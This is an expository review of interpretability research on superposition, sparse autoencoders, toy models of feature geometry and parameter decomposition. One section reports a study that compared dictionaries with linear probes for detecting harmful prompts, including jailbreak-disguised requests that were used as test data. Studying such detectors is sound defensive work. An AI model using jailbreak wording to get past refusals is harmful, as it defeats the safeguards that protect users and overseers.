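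Most of the findings about language models come from sparse autoencoders, so they test several assumptions at once. One, from the toy model of superposition, is that networks store sparse features along overlapping directions. Dictionaries add assumptions about how to recover those features, for instance that the sparsest reconstruction uses the network's own features. A failure counts against the toy model only if errors in the recovery assumptions cannot explain it by themselves.

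### Five assumptions

Shi and colleagues list five things that dictionary learning assumes about features. The toy model shares only three of them.

| Assumption | Shared by the toy model? | Findings that bear on it | Strength of the case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features are linear | Yes | Circles and curves, but these lie in flat subspaces | No clear failure |
| Each feature is one-dimensional | Yes | Days and months on circles, character counts on a curve | Shapes well established, their reading as single features disputed |
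| Features are sparse | Yes | Error that levels off as dictionaries grow | Suggestive, but poor training could also cause it |
| A single layer is enough to find a feature | Does not arise | Latents that span many layers | Weak |
| Activations reveal which features are the true ones | No, the researcher supplies them | Splitting, absorption, hedging, latents that change between runs | Strong |

The evidence on layers comes from crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers at once. Some of their latents have sizeable directions in most layers. The layers may store such a feature jointly, or one layer may produce it and later ones amplify it.

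The best-established failures concern the last assumption, which the toy model never made. The strongest evidence against the toy model itself is against its assumption that features are one-dimensional, but the days of the week may turn out to be seven separate states rather than one multidimensional feature.

### Failures that superposition cannot explain

Absorption occurs even when features are perpendicular, so overlap between features does not cause it. A more general way to test whether the toy model or the dictionaries failed is to train dictionaries on data constructed to satisfy the superposition hypothesis. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Besides the version with equally common features, it included a more realistic one, in which the rarest features occur about three times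 in a million samples and the most common in about 6% of samples. In this version, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The hypothesis cannot be at fault here, but the test is harder than the real task, unless language models have many more features active at once than dictionaries suggest. In the test, about 20 features are active at a time in 100 dimensions. If each has the value 1, the interference on any other feature is typically about √(20/100), or 0.45. Around 40 of the inactive features would then give a reading above 1, so even someone who knew every direction could not tell from dot products alone which features were active. If 100 features are active in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the typical interference is only about 0.2 and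 such errors almost disappear.

Shi and colleagues describe a similar result from a trained network. In a 2024 study, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on the activations of a model trained on chess transcripts. The best dictionary scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single latents identify properties of the board, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. The probes had labels to learn from and the dictionaries did not, but the probes' success shows that the model represents these properties linearly and that the dictionary failed to isolate many of them.

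One might still expect superposition to explain the error that remains in large dictionaries, since overlapping directions have to interfere. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared dot products between different directions add up to at least

n(n − m)/m.

Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, reach this minimum. Their six ordered pairs each have a squared dot product of ¼, for a total of 1.5. The bound limits how well a linear readout can recover feature values, whereas a dictionary's error measures how well it rebuilds the activation. If a dictionary had every direction and every value right, its error would be zero however much the directions overlapped. Widening a dictionary adds latents but does not change the number of features in the model, so the way its error falls with width cannot test the bound.

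### Dictionaries with random parts

Dictionaries do well on many of the usual evaluations, and Korznikov and colleagues tested whether they need the right directions to do so. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and kept part of each one random. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting points. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those starting points. In a third, the encoder was random, and training adjusted only its thresholds and the decoder.

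| Evaluation | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting when a latent fires from a description of it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores of 0.79 and 0.73 come from the version whose directions could move, and that version can learn more than it might seem. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter control with completely fixed directions scored lower, at 0.58 on variance and 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts. It still detected concepts as well as the trained dictionary, with both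 scoring 0.70 when 225 latents were active.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the result on concepts to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. The scores for descriptions are less surprising because they depend on when a latent fires. The encoder determines this, and the versions with random directions had a trained encoder. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

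Other tests do separate trained directions from random ones. Shi and colleagues report that the trained dictionaries' lead in detecting concepts grows to between 3% and 8% when five latents can be combined. When Makelov and colleagues edited a few latents to try to control GPT-2's answers in the task about Mary and John, a dictionary with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. But the test of changing facts was informative only at this one layer. At the two other sites Korznikov and colleagues tried, one of them in Llama 3 8B, trained and partly random dictionaries all scored near 0.5.

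These controls show that a good score is not enough to conclude that a dictionary has found the model's features. Dictionaries may still learn something from training, and Korznikov and colleagues present the controls as a criticism of the evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders as such. The controls are not evidence against superposition, but they weaken the case for it, because the success of dictionaries was a main reason to think that language models store features this way.

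### The arrangement of features

In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, an essay written at Apollo Research, Mendel (2024) argues that superposition would be an incomplete account even if dictionaries worked perfectly. Mendel's test of understanding is whether you can describe a model's activations, using only concepts you understand, well enough for someone else to build a substitute that works as well. With superposition alone, you could say what each feature means and when it fires, and that any nearly perpendicular directions will do. The substitute would then have a direction for each day of the week, but nothing would put Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. Mendel counts handing over the dictionary's decoder weights as cheating, because you do not understand those numbers either.

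The order of the days is one of several signs that the arrangement matters. When a wide dictionary splits a latent, the new latents tend to lie close together. Two-dimensional maps of a dictionary's directions, which place similar directions near each other, also show elaborate groupings by meaning. Mendel argues that such a map should look like a random mess if superposition explained everything important about the directions.

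How damaging this is depends on which version of the superposition hypothesis one means. One reader of the essay described a version in which the total interference on a feature matters but not which other features it comes from, and judged it pretty well falsified. The toy model doesn't imply that version, though. In the 2022 experiments, the arrangement of features already depended on which ones occurred together, although the experiments produced nothing like the order of the calendar.

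Adam Scherlis, reviewing the essay later, agreed with its main point but thought Mendel had conceded too much by letting the description include correlations between features. A full list of the similarities between directions determines the directions, except for an overall rotation, so it would already contain the circle of days. That is correct, but the list would not explain the circle, and Scherlis had not heard of a better theory that does.

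A researcher on the circles paper by Engels and colleagues replied that their search had found few such shapes, but agreed that the picture of features as independent, nearly perpendicular directions is wrong.

Mendel sees three possible outcomes: a collection of unrelated special cases, a theory that adds to superposition, or a theory that replaces it. A thought experiment shows how a replacement theory could still explain why dictionaries succeed. In it, every sentence is a point in a space where distance measures difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats lies near sentences about blue things and near sentences about boats. A clustering method would find a "blue" group and a "boat" group, although the space is organised by distance and has no such units. If training a dictionary is like clustering, the dictionary could have sensible latents even if the model does not store features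 as a sum of directions.

### Direct evidence in language models

Direct evidence would have to avoid this problem. According to Shi and colleagues, a researcher would need to list features, fix a type of decoder and a required accuracy, and show that the decoder can read more of those features than the layer has dimensions. A layer of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the decoder would have to read more than 2,304 features, each justified by something other than a dictionary. Shi and colleagues found no such count for any trained network.

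*Representational Capacity* (2026) calls dictionary studies "direct empirical evidence for superposition". It argues that these studies found far more features than there are dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. But researchers choose how many latents a dictionary has, and if they choose more latents than dimensions, its directions will overlap whatever the model does. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, part of a website that grades claims about the insides of networks, is more convincing. It notes that the extra latents could also come from redundant encoding or from a dictionary that is too wide, and calls superposition "a validated theory looking for a confirmed instance in a real model".

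*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) comes closest to a direct measurement. Liu, Liu and Gore trained a variant of the toy model in which they could control how many features it stored. When it stored all of them, the average squared overlap between directions fell in proportion to 1/m as the number of dimensions m grew, and so did the loss, over a wide range of feature frequencies. In four families of open language models, they found that the loss also falls roughly as 1/m and that the vectors in the output layer overlap about as much as the toy model predicts.

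This is a quantitative success for the toy model, but it covers only the output layer, where Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. That layer has tens of thousands of token vectors in at most a few thousand dimensions, so a model that has to be able to predict every token could hardly avoid overlapping vectors. Researchers use dictionaries to find features in the middle layers, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

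*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) might at first seem to show that there are no overlapping directions to disentangle. Nalagatla and colleagues read a model's activations one dimension at a time, using only whether each number was positive or negative. For a concept such as animals, they took up to 50 example tokens and found the dimensions whose sign best separated these from the rest of the vocabulary. They then scored any token by the share of those dimensions that had the expected sign. In four language models, this identified nearly all of 175 concepts almost perfectly. The signs of different dimensions also shared almost no information (less than 0.006 bits per pair).

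Nalagatla and colleagues say that their result does not refute superposition, since the same method also decodes the toy model. Their concepts are a kind of direction, because each list of expected signs is a vector of plus ones, minus ones and zeros, and counting agreements amounts to taking a dot product with it. In one model with 2,560 dimensions, an automatic search found 682,323 such concepts, too many to all be perpendicular. The search grouped tokens with similar signs but did not establish that the model uses each group, so this number is not a count of features.

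The result is stronger evidence against dictionaries than against superposition. On four text-classification datasets, sign patterns taken from Gemma 3 4B's output weights, without further training, achieved 92% to 100% of a trained dictionary's advantage over chance.

Theory can show how much superposition is possible, but not how much a model actually uses. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if few features are active at once, the number a layer can store and make available to a linear readout can grow exponentially with the layer's dimensions. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) adds that a model might pack its features more densely than that. A standard dictionary decides in a single step which latents are active, but a language model could separate features gradually over many layers. If it did,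 dictionaries would miss features because of how they read activations, even if all the toy model's assumptions about storage were true.

The error barely fell when Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which is some evidence against this explanation. But gradient pursuit used the directions learned with the original encoder, so it could not have recovered features whose directions were wrong.

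## Can richer toy models reproduce what the first one missed?

If the toy model of superposition is a useful simplification, researchers should be able to relax one of its assumptions, retrain the same kind of network, and get some of the structures found in language models. This has worked, which is the best argument for calling the later findings corrections. Networks almost identical to the 2022 one produce clusters of related features and a circle of months when their data comes from real text. But it has worked mostly for one or two assumptions at a time, and different teams have relaxed different assumptions in ways that do not obviously fit together.

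### Words that occur together

Most of the 2022 experiments used independent features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) kept the network and its equations but used data from Wikipedia. The researchers divided the text into passages of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each of 10,000 common words is a feature, with value 1 if it occurs in the passage and 0 if it does not. The researchers still know all the features, but the correlations between them now come from real text. For instance, January occurs with February and December more often than with August.

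Interference between independent features is noise that the ReLU has to remove, but interference between correlated features can be useful. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passages, so when "December" also produces a signal for "Christmas", that signal will often be right. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

Without the ReLU, the problem has an exact solution. The best WᵀW is a projection P that keeps the m directions in which the data varies most and discards the rest. If the data varies in no more than m directions, the reconstruction is perfect, and the interference on feature i equals

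(1 − Pᵢᵢ)fᵢ

where fᵢ is the feature's deviation from its average. The interference is then a scaled copy of the signal. Suppose twelve features lie evenly around a circle in two dimensions. Pᵢᵢ is 2/12, so a feature's own direction supplies one sixth of its readout and the other eleven features supply five sixths.

This solution also needs smaller weights. Its squared weights add up to 2 in the example, compared with about 12 for filtering out interference, which needs directions of length about one. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, therefore favours constructive interference.

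To see which solution training produces, the team generated twelve features from a hidden angle. Each feature had a fixed place on a circle and was more likely to be active when the angle was close to it. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the original toy model, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction. The circle was already in the data, so this experiment shows only that a network with few enough dimensions preserves it. The example also gives up sparsity as well as independence, since about four of the twelve features are active at once with the default settings in the paper's appendix.

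The Wikipedia data is a better test because nobody built a circle into it. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, with words such as "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no month's direction was perpendicular to all the others.

The ReLU still matters in this network. When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructs it. In real passages, related words such as the band members' surnames raise the R² for "Beatles" above 0.5, and they improve its reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contain it. When those related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppress the false signal. In an 800-dimensional network, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another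 4,073 needed a nonlinear one.

The directions also form clusters by topic, as dictionary directions do in language models. The clusters were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but adding weight decay at 800 made them distinct again. Clustering doesn't show that the network stores a word well, because words with an R² below 0.3 cluster too. The network places these words according to which other words they appear with.

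This correction recovers the old result well, since the network is the same and the opposite pairs come back when there is more room. It does less well at prediction. Researchers already knew about circles and clusters, and the paper was written to explain them. The effect of weight decay and the finding that Roman numerals keep their order in wider networks than months do are new, but the evidence for both comes from the team's own small networks.

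The result for passages also may not apply to language models. A passage can contain several months, whereas a language model's activation at the word "March" mostly concerns one. Language models are transformers, and the team did find the circle in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words seen so far, which is nearly the autoencoder's task.

### Why the months are in order

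Mendel objected that superposition does not explain why the days of the week are in order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation of such arrangements for months, years and places. They start with word embeddings, older and simpler models that give each word a single vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Such a model approximately learns the main patterns in a table with the entries

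Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which words i and j occur together. An entry is zero if two words occur together only as often as chance would predict.

Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of the table is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the main patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves. A month at angle θ in the year gets the coordinates

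(a₁cos θ, a₁sin θ, a₂cos 2θ, a₂sin 2θ, …)

The first two make a circle and the rest add ripples. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the sizes are approximately

aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ says how far apart, in half-years, two months can be before the association fades. For σ = 1, the second wave is about half the size of the first. Years do not repeat, so for them the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted shapes match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of a large language model.

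The theory also predicted two results that nobody had used to build it. Plotting any two of the main directions for years against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the figure that two combined oscillations trace. A linear probe that reads the year from the first r directions should have a squared error proportional to 1/r. Both predictions held in the Wikipedia embeddings. Of the richer models, this one has the best claim to have predicted something new, although the team confirmed these results only in word embeddings.

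The team then erased all the co-occurrences between months from the table. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (The team left out May, which is also a verb.) Words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" belong to particular seasons, and their links to the months are enough to restore the order. In a separate test, a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore it, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The erased entries are only 144 numbers, whereas the seasonal pattern runs through much of the vocabulary.

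This account and the previous one disagree about whether the circle depends on compression. In the autoencoder, compression produces the circle, which disappears once every feature has its own dimension. In a word embedding, the circle is present even with as many dimensions as words, because the model's task is to reproduce the co-occurrences. A language model predicts words from other words, which seems closer to the second task. The circles are also clear in Llama 3 8B, a far larger model than GPT-2 small, although weight decay could explain that too. Training language models of several widths with and without weight decay would help to distinguish the two accounts.

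Karkada and colleagues' theory does not reproduce the 2022 results. It contains no ReLU, and the entries between different words are all zero when the words are independent, so it would not produce opposite pairs or pentagons. It is better understood as a second model that explains something the first could not. It also does not account for the biggest difference between language models and word embeddings, which is that a language model's vector for a word changes with context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer, and the theory does not explain how.

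### Connections that come from crowding

The toy model can also be a model of computation. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, start from its formula:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

One can treat WᵀW as a table of connections between features in a layer that only copies each feature. The diagonal entries do the copying. The off-diagonal entries exist because features had to share dimensions, and Olah and colleagues call them interference weights. In a language model, interference weights would mislead anyone who tried to read circuits directly from the model's weights, because many of the connections would have no purpose.

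*Towards Monosemanticity* plotted the weights that connect each latent in a one-layer language model to the tokens the model can output. Olah and colleagues later trained a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active 2% of the time, and stopped the training early. The distribution of its weights resembled the one for a latent that fires on Hebrew text. When they trained a second copy from a different starting point, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in the two copies were unrelated. The language model had shown a similar pattern.

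The match broke down for the base64 latent. Its useful weights and interference weights overlap in size, so no cutoff separates them, whereas the toy model's useful weights were larger. The team therefore replaced copying with a harder task, in which each output depends on several inputs:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

The network has to approximate this through a narrow layer, with separate weights for going in and coming out. The team wanted a version that met four conditions:

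1. Useful and interference weights overlap in size.
2. Two training runs do not always end in the same arrangement.
3. They do not end in two arrangements that make completely different choices about which weights to use.
4. All of this still holds when training has converged.

A model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, divided into eight blocks, met the first three conditions but not the fourth. The 2022 model is a special case of the new one, with A set to the identity, v set to zero and the two sets of weights tied together. The new model does badly on prediction. The team searched for settings that would reproduce a known pattern, and the pattern lasts only if training stops at a suitable moment. Stopping early may be harmless, since language models do not train to full convergence either, but the toy model provides no rule for when to stop. Olah and colleagues call the note very preliminary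 and ask readers to have low confidence in it. It shows that crowding could produce the patterns seen in the language model, but does not establish whether crowding is the actual cause.

### Hierarchy, correlation and 16,384 features

None of these models deals directly with general and specific features, which cause absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a large artificial data set that includes them. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which about 34 are active at a time, and it combines more departures from the first toy model than any of the others:

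- **Hierarchy.** 10,880 of the features form 128 trees, in which a specific feature can be active only when its parent is, and is stronger when its parent is stronger.
- **Mutual exclusion.** Only one child of the same parent can be active at once, as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird.
- **Correlation.** Groups of features tend to occur together beyond what the hierarchy requires.
- **Unequal frequency.** The most common features have a base probability of 40%, and the rarest 0.05%.

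The features are still one-dimensional, and the activation is still a plain sum of their directions.

Dictionaries trained on this data show several faults familiar from language models. Matryoshka dictionaries had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. When more latents were allowed to fire, they detected more of their features' occurrences but also fired more often when those features were absent. The best dictionary reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting features, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained on labels. A new result came from dictionaries that use matching pursuit, a method that picks latents one after another. As the feature directions overlapped more, these dictionaries reconstructed the data better, but their latents matched the features less well. They were using the overlaps to improve reconstruction, which may explain why they do badly on language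 models, though no one can vary the overlap there to check.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the dictionaries and their training, not in the hypothesis that features are linear. Their results support the claim about dictionaries and training well, although a dictionary of 4,096 latents cannot have one for each of 16,384 features. They chose that width because they expect language models to have more features than any dictionary has latents. The results do not, however, rule out a problem with the hypothesis. Dictionaries that fail on linear features would presumably fail on language models even if the features there were linear, but those features may also be nonlinear, and data built from linear features cannot show whether they are.

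The benchmark is still useful, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used it to check whether popular scores reward dictionaries for finding true features. But it is incomplete as a correction of the toy model in another way, because the software assigns feature directions almost at random instead of having a network learn them. Switching off the hierarchy and the correlations therefore produces data like that of 2022, but never reproduces the pentagon in which the 2022 model learned to arrange its features.

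### Do the repairs combine?

The benchmark gives correlated features random directions. Prieto and colleagues found that when a network has to store such features, their directions move towards those of the features they occur with. The benchmark therefore includes the correlations but not their main known effect on geometry, and dictionaries might do better or worse on data that had both.

Other models also correct one unrealistic assumption but make another. In the main experiments of *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, all perpendicular to one another, so there was no superposition. Fel and colleagues mixed 64 straight features with 64 curved ones in 128 dimensions, but chose which were active independently of their meaning and placed them at random. Michaud and colleagues used a scaling model to study whether curved features take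 latents from rarer ones. The model assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that no latent serves two features. Michaud and colleagues say that real features violate the first assumption and absorption violates the second, but they accept both "for the sake of expedience".

| Model | Correlated features | Hierarchy | Curved features | Overlapping directions | Network learns the arrangement |
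|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prieto and colleagues | Yes | Only as it occurs in text | No | Yes | Yes |
| *SynthSAEBench* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *Sparse but Wrong* | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Fel and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Michaud and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Michaud and colleagues need to assume in their scaling model that features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so that they can treat each feature's loss separately. This assumption rules out superposition, because a space cannot contain more perpendicular subspaces than it has dimensions. The model therefore shows how curved features would affect a dictionary in a network without superposition. The effect could be similar in a network with superposition, but the derivation does not establish this.

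Two of the repairs conflict over what counts as interference. Olah and colleagues call interference weights "essentially noise", yet in the network trained on Wikipedia the connection from "December" to "Christmas" is useful. They give two main definitions of an interference weight, which can classify the same weight differently when features are correlated. One compares a weight with the value it would have if every feature had its own dimension. The December connection is interference by this definition, because with enough dimensions it would be zero. The other measures how much the loss changes when the weight is removed, and by this definition the connection is real. An appendix to their note shows that correlation also changes the weights. When two groups of features never occurred together, the weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large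 and negative.

Some evidence suggests that a model can combine straight and curved features. Karkada and colleagues extended their theory to words that vary both by season and by yes-or-no attributes, such as the one that separates "king" from "queen", and the months still formed a circle. Bhalla and colleagues describe activations as sums of points on manifolds, which reduces to the original description when every manifold is a straight ray. Their description covers both kinds of feature, but it does not specify how a network would arrange them.

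No model yet has correlated, hierarchical and curved features that a network arranges for itself in too few dimensions, though nobody has shown that such a model is impossible. Knuuttila and Morgan's warning about putting causes back into a model applies here. The causes interact, so results from models with one repair each cannot simply be added up. Correlation changes the features' directions, which determine how much overlap the ReLU has to filter and a dictionary has to untangle.

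### Twelve features or one?

Prieto and colleagues argue that a circle of months is no evidence against one-dimensional features, since twelve such features can produce a circle. The revised superposition hypothesis of Engels and colleagues instead treats the circle as a single feature that needs two dimensions. These are rival explanations for any particular circle, and the first currently has better support for days and months. The days behave like seven separate states, and Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B does not add months by rotating around the circle.

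The two accounts can both be right within the same model. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there, from value-coding features, which hold a quantity such as a coordinate or a cosine. They trained a network to predict in which of eight compass directions one American city lies from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated, but the network still learned a map. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the positions of the others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the two coordinates and averaging out the rest of each city's vector reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing the coordinates reduced it to 22%. The network therefore uses the map to do its task, and correlation cannot explain the map. Llama seems to have both kinds of feature, with a circle of months that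 it does not rotate and circles of numbers that it uses for addition.

To tell the two readings apart, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape follows from what occurs together in the data. That works for their cities, but it cannot settle the original dispute about months, because months occur together in calendar order and that order is also useful for reasoning about them. The two readings also overlap. In Karkada and colleagues' explanation, the months form a circle because many words depend on one continuous quantity, the time of year. A network could store every month as a separate feature and still have a plane in which the angle tracks the season of the text. Whether that plane counts as a feature depends on whether later layers use the angle or only the months.

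Character counts are harder to explain with correlated one-dimensional features. Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the count itself, and the text contains no words for "42 characters" and "43 characters" that could occur near each other. The rippled curve resembles the one that Karkada and colleagues derive for years, and both come from compressing vectors that are similar to their neighbours. For years that similarity comes from the text, but for character counts it presumably comes from the task the model uses them for. A toy model of the character-count curve would have to include that task, which neither the 2022 network nor the one trained on Wikipedia does.

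## Has the effort to correct the picture stalled?

Each of the richer toy models corrects one or two assumptions, but nobody has combined the corrections. Lee Sharkey, who helped run an early trial of sparse autoencoders, made a similar complaint about the whole field in June 2025 and thought it had entered a crisis. Since then, Sharkey and others have tried to replace dictionaries, while the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned to more practical work.

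### The case for a crisis

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Sharkey uses "crisis" in the sense of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn thought that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a shared set of concepts and methods, a paradigm. The puzzles they cannot solve accumulate as anomalies until people start to question the basic assumptions, and the crisis ends when most of them adopt a new paradigm. Sharkey sees the same pattern on a smaller scale in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers first studied single neurons, and polysemantic neurons were the anomaly they could not deal with. "Toy Models of Superposition" and sparse autoencoders offered a way out, but by 2025 they had anomalies of their own:

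- No one has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- No general method identifies multi-dimensional features or shows where one ends and another begins.
- Superposition does not explain how features are arranged.
- Small dictionaries miss features, and the latents of large ones break down into others.
- Latents split and absorb each other, which suggests that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimize.
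- It is unclear what it means for a representation to span several layers or attention heads.
- Attempts to use latents for practical tasks have had mixed results.

Sharkey's more serious criticism is that the partial solutions are "incoherent with each other". The main example is the sixth item, for which researchers have proposed separate fixes for layers and for attention heads. Sharkey thinks these fixes either conflict or don't address the other items on the list.

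The list is fair, but it doesn't show that progress has stopped. Karkada and colleagues' later theory of why the months are in order was progress by Lakatos's standard, because it made new predictions that held. Nested dictionaries greatly reduced absorption but brought back hedging, which is the kind of partial fix Sharkey complains about. A crisis in Kuhn's sense depends partly on the mood of researchers. Sharkey calls the essay vague and subjective, and accepts that researchers can still make real progress with the existing methods. Sharkey works on a rival method, which is a reason to check the diagnosis but not to dismiss it.

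### Detecting harmful prompts

For Sharkey, the final straw was a negative result from Google DeepMind. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if dictionaries are ever to help with ambitious goals, they should already be useful for something. They compared dictionaries with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

They expected this task to suit dictionaries. A linear probe uses every dimension of the activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few latents is less able to do that and should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

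The training data had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The team disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, wording meant to get past a model's refusals. They also turned some harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that the probes had not been trained on.

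The linear probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, and they did well on new prompts of familiar kinds but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

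Reconstruction error was part of the problem. A linear probe trained on a dictionary's reconstructions scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones than a probe trained on the original activations. The reconstructions had therefore lost information about harmful intent that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

Dictionaries did help the team find flaws in its data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two training collections, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team cleaned up such differences before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple methods, both at finding flaws in datasets and at classification.

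Smith and colleagues concluded that dictionaries were unlikely to transform interpretability, and they made improving them a lower research priority. They also cited negative results from other groups on steering models and on making them forget things. The probing result is weaker evidence on whether dictionaries find a model's features, because harmful intent may be a mixture of many features. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for it, while a probe could still find the mixture. The team admitted that it was no longer sure an ideal dictionary should outperform a probe on this task.

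### Taking the weights apart

Sharkey's proposed way out is parameter decomposition, which breaks up a network's weights instead of its activations. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece adds u_c to the output, scaled by how far the incoming activation points along v_c. There can be more pieces than W has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition. The pieces and the remainder add up to the original weights, so they describe the model itself, whereas a transcoder is a substitute for part of it.

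*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes two earlier versions of the method. The first split the weights of a whole network into large components and kept only the most important ones on each example. The second introduced the small pieces and a trained function that estimates which of them the model needs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, including Sharkey, extended the method to a complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

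Their training favours pieces that the model needs on few tokens and keeps the remainder small. It also requires that switching off the pieces the model doesn't need on a given token, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The remainder always counts as unneeded. No one can test every combination, so the training tries random ones and searches for those that change the predictions most.

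This last requirement discourages splitting. Suppose a model uses one mechanism, uvᵀ, in both French and German text, and a decomposition has a full copy of it for each language. The two copies add up to 2uvᵀ, so the remainder has to be −uvᵀ. On French text, the decomposition treats only the French copy as necessary. If the German copy and the remainder are both off, the output is correct. If the German copy is on and the remainder is off, the output is twice what it should be. If the German copy is off and the remainder is on, the output is zero. A sparse autoencoder has no such check, and its objective can be the same whether one latent is active in both languages or each language has its own latent.

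In the essay, Sharkey expected the sum alone to prevent splitting and absorption, but the example shows that a remainder can always make the sum correct. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case, a decomposition that has a separate made-up component for every input.

Absorption is harder to rule out, even with the stricter requirement. In the earlier example, "short" never occurs without "starts with S". Suppose a weight matrix simply copies both features. The obvious way to split it is into w₁w₁ᵀ and w₂w₂ᵀ, but w₁(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ and (w₁ + w₂)w₂ᵀ have the same sum and show complete absorption. On "short", the activation is w₁ + w₂, so the first piece of this second pair outputs zero and switching it off changes nothing. The second pair passes every check and needs only one piece on "short" instead of two, so training would favour it. The cancellation is exact only because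 both features have a strength of 1. If their strengths varied independently, the model would usually need both pieces.

To handle multi-dimensional features, Sharkey proposes defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. The days of the week would then be one feature if, in the shortest description of the network, the weights that use the circle that represents them count as one mechanism, and several features otherwise. This would give a long-running dispute a definite answer, if researchers can find the shortest description. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping pieces into larger mechanisms, but they did not tune it carefully and rarely used it.

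### What parameter decomposition has achieved

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, in 2025 the method had been applied to only a single layer of GPT-2 small. Their own model has four layers and 67 million parameters, which is still tiny. They divided 24 of its weight matrices, all except those that convert tokens to and from activations, into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these are used, and the model needs an average of 205 on each token.

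They measured how well the model predicts text with different pieces switched on and the remainder left out. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that would produce an equally good model:

| Pieces switched on | Prediction loss | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
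| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

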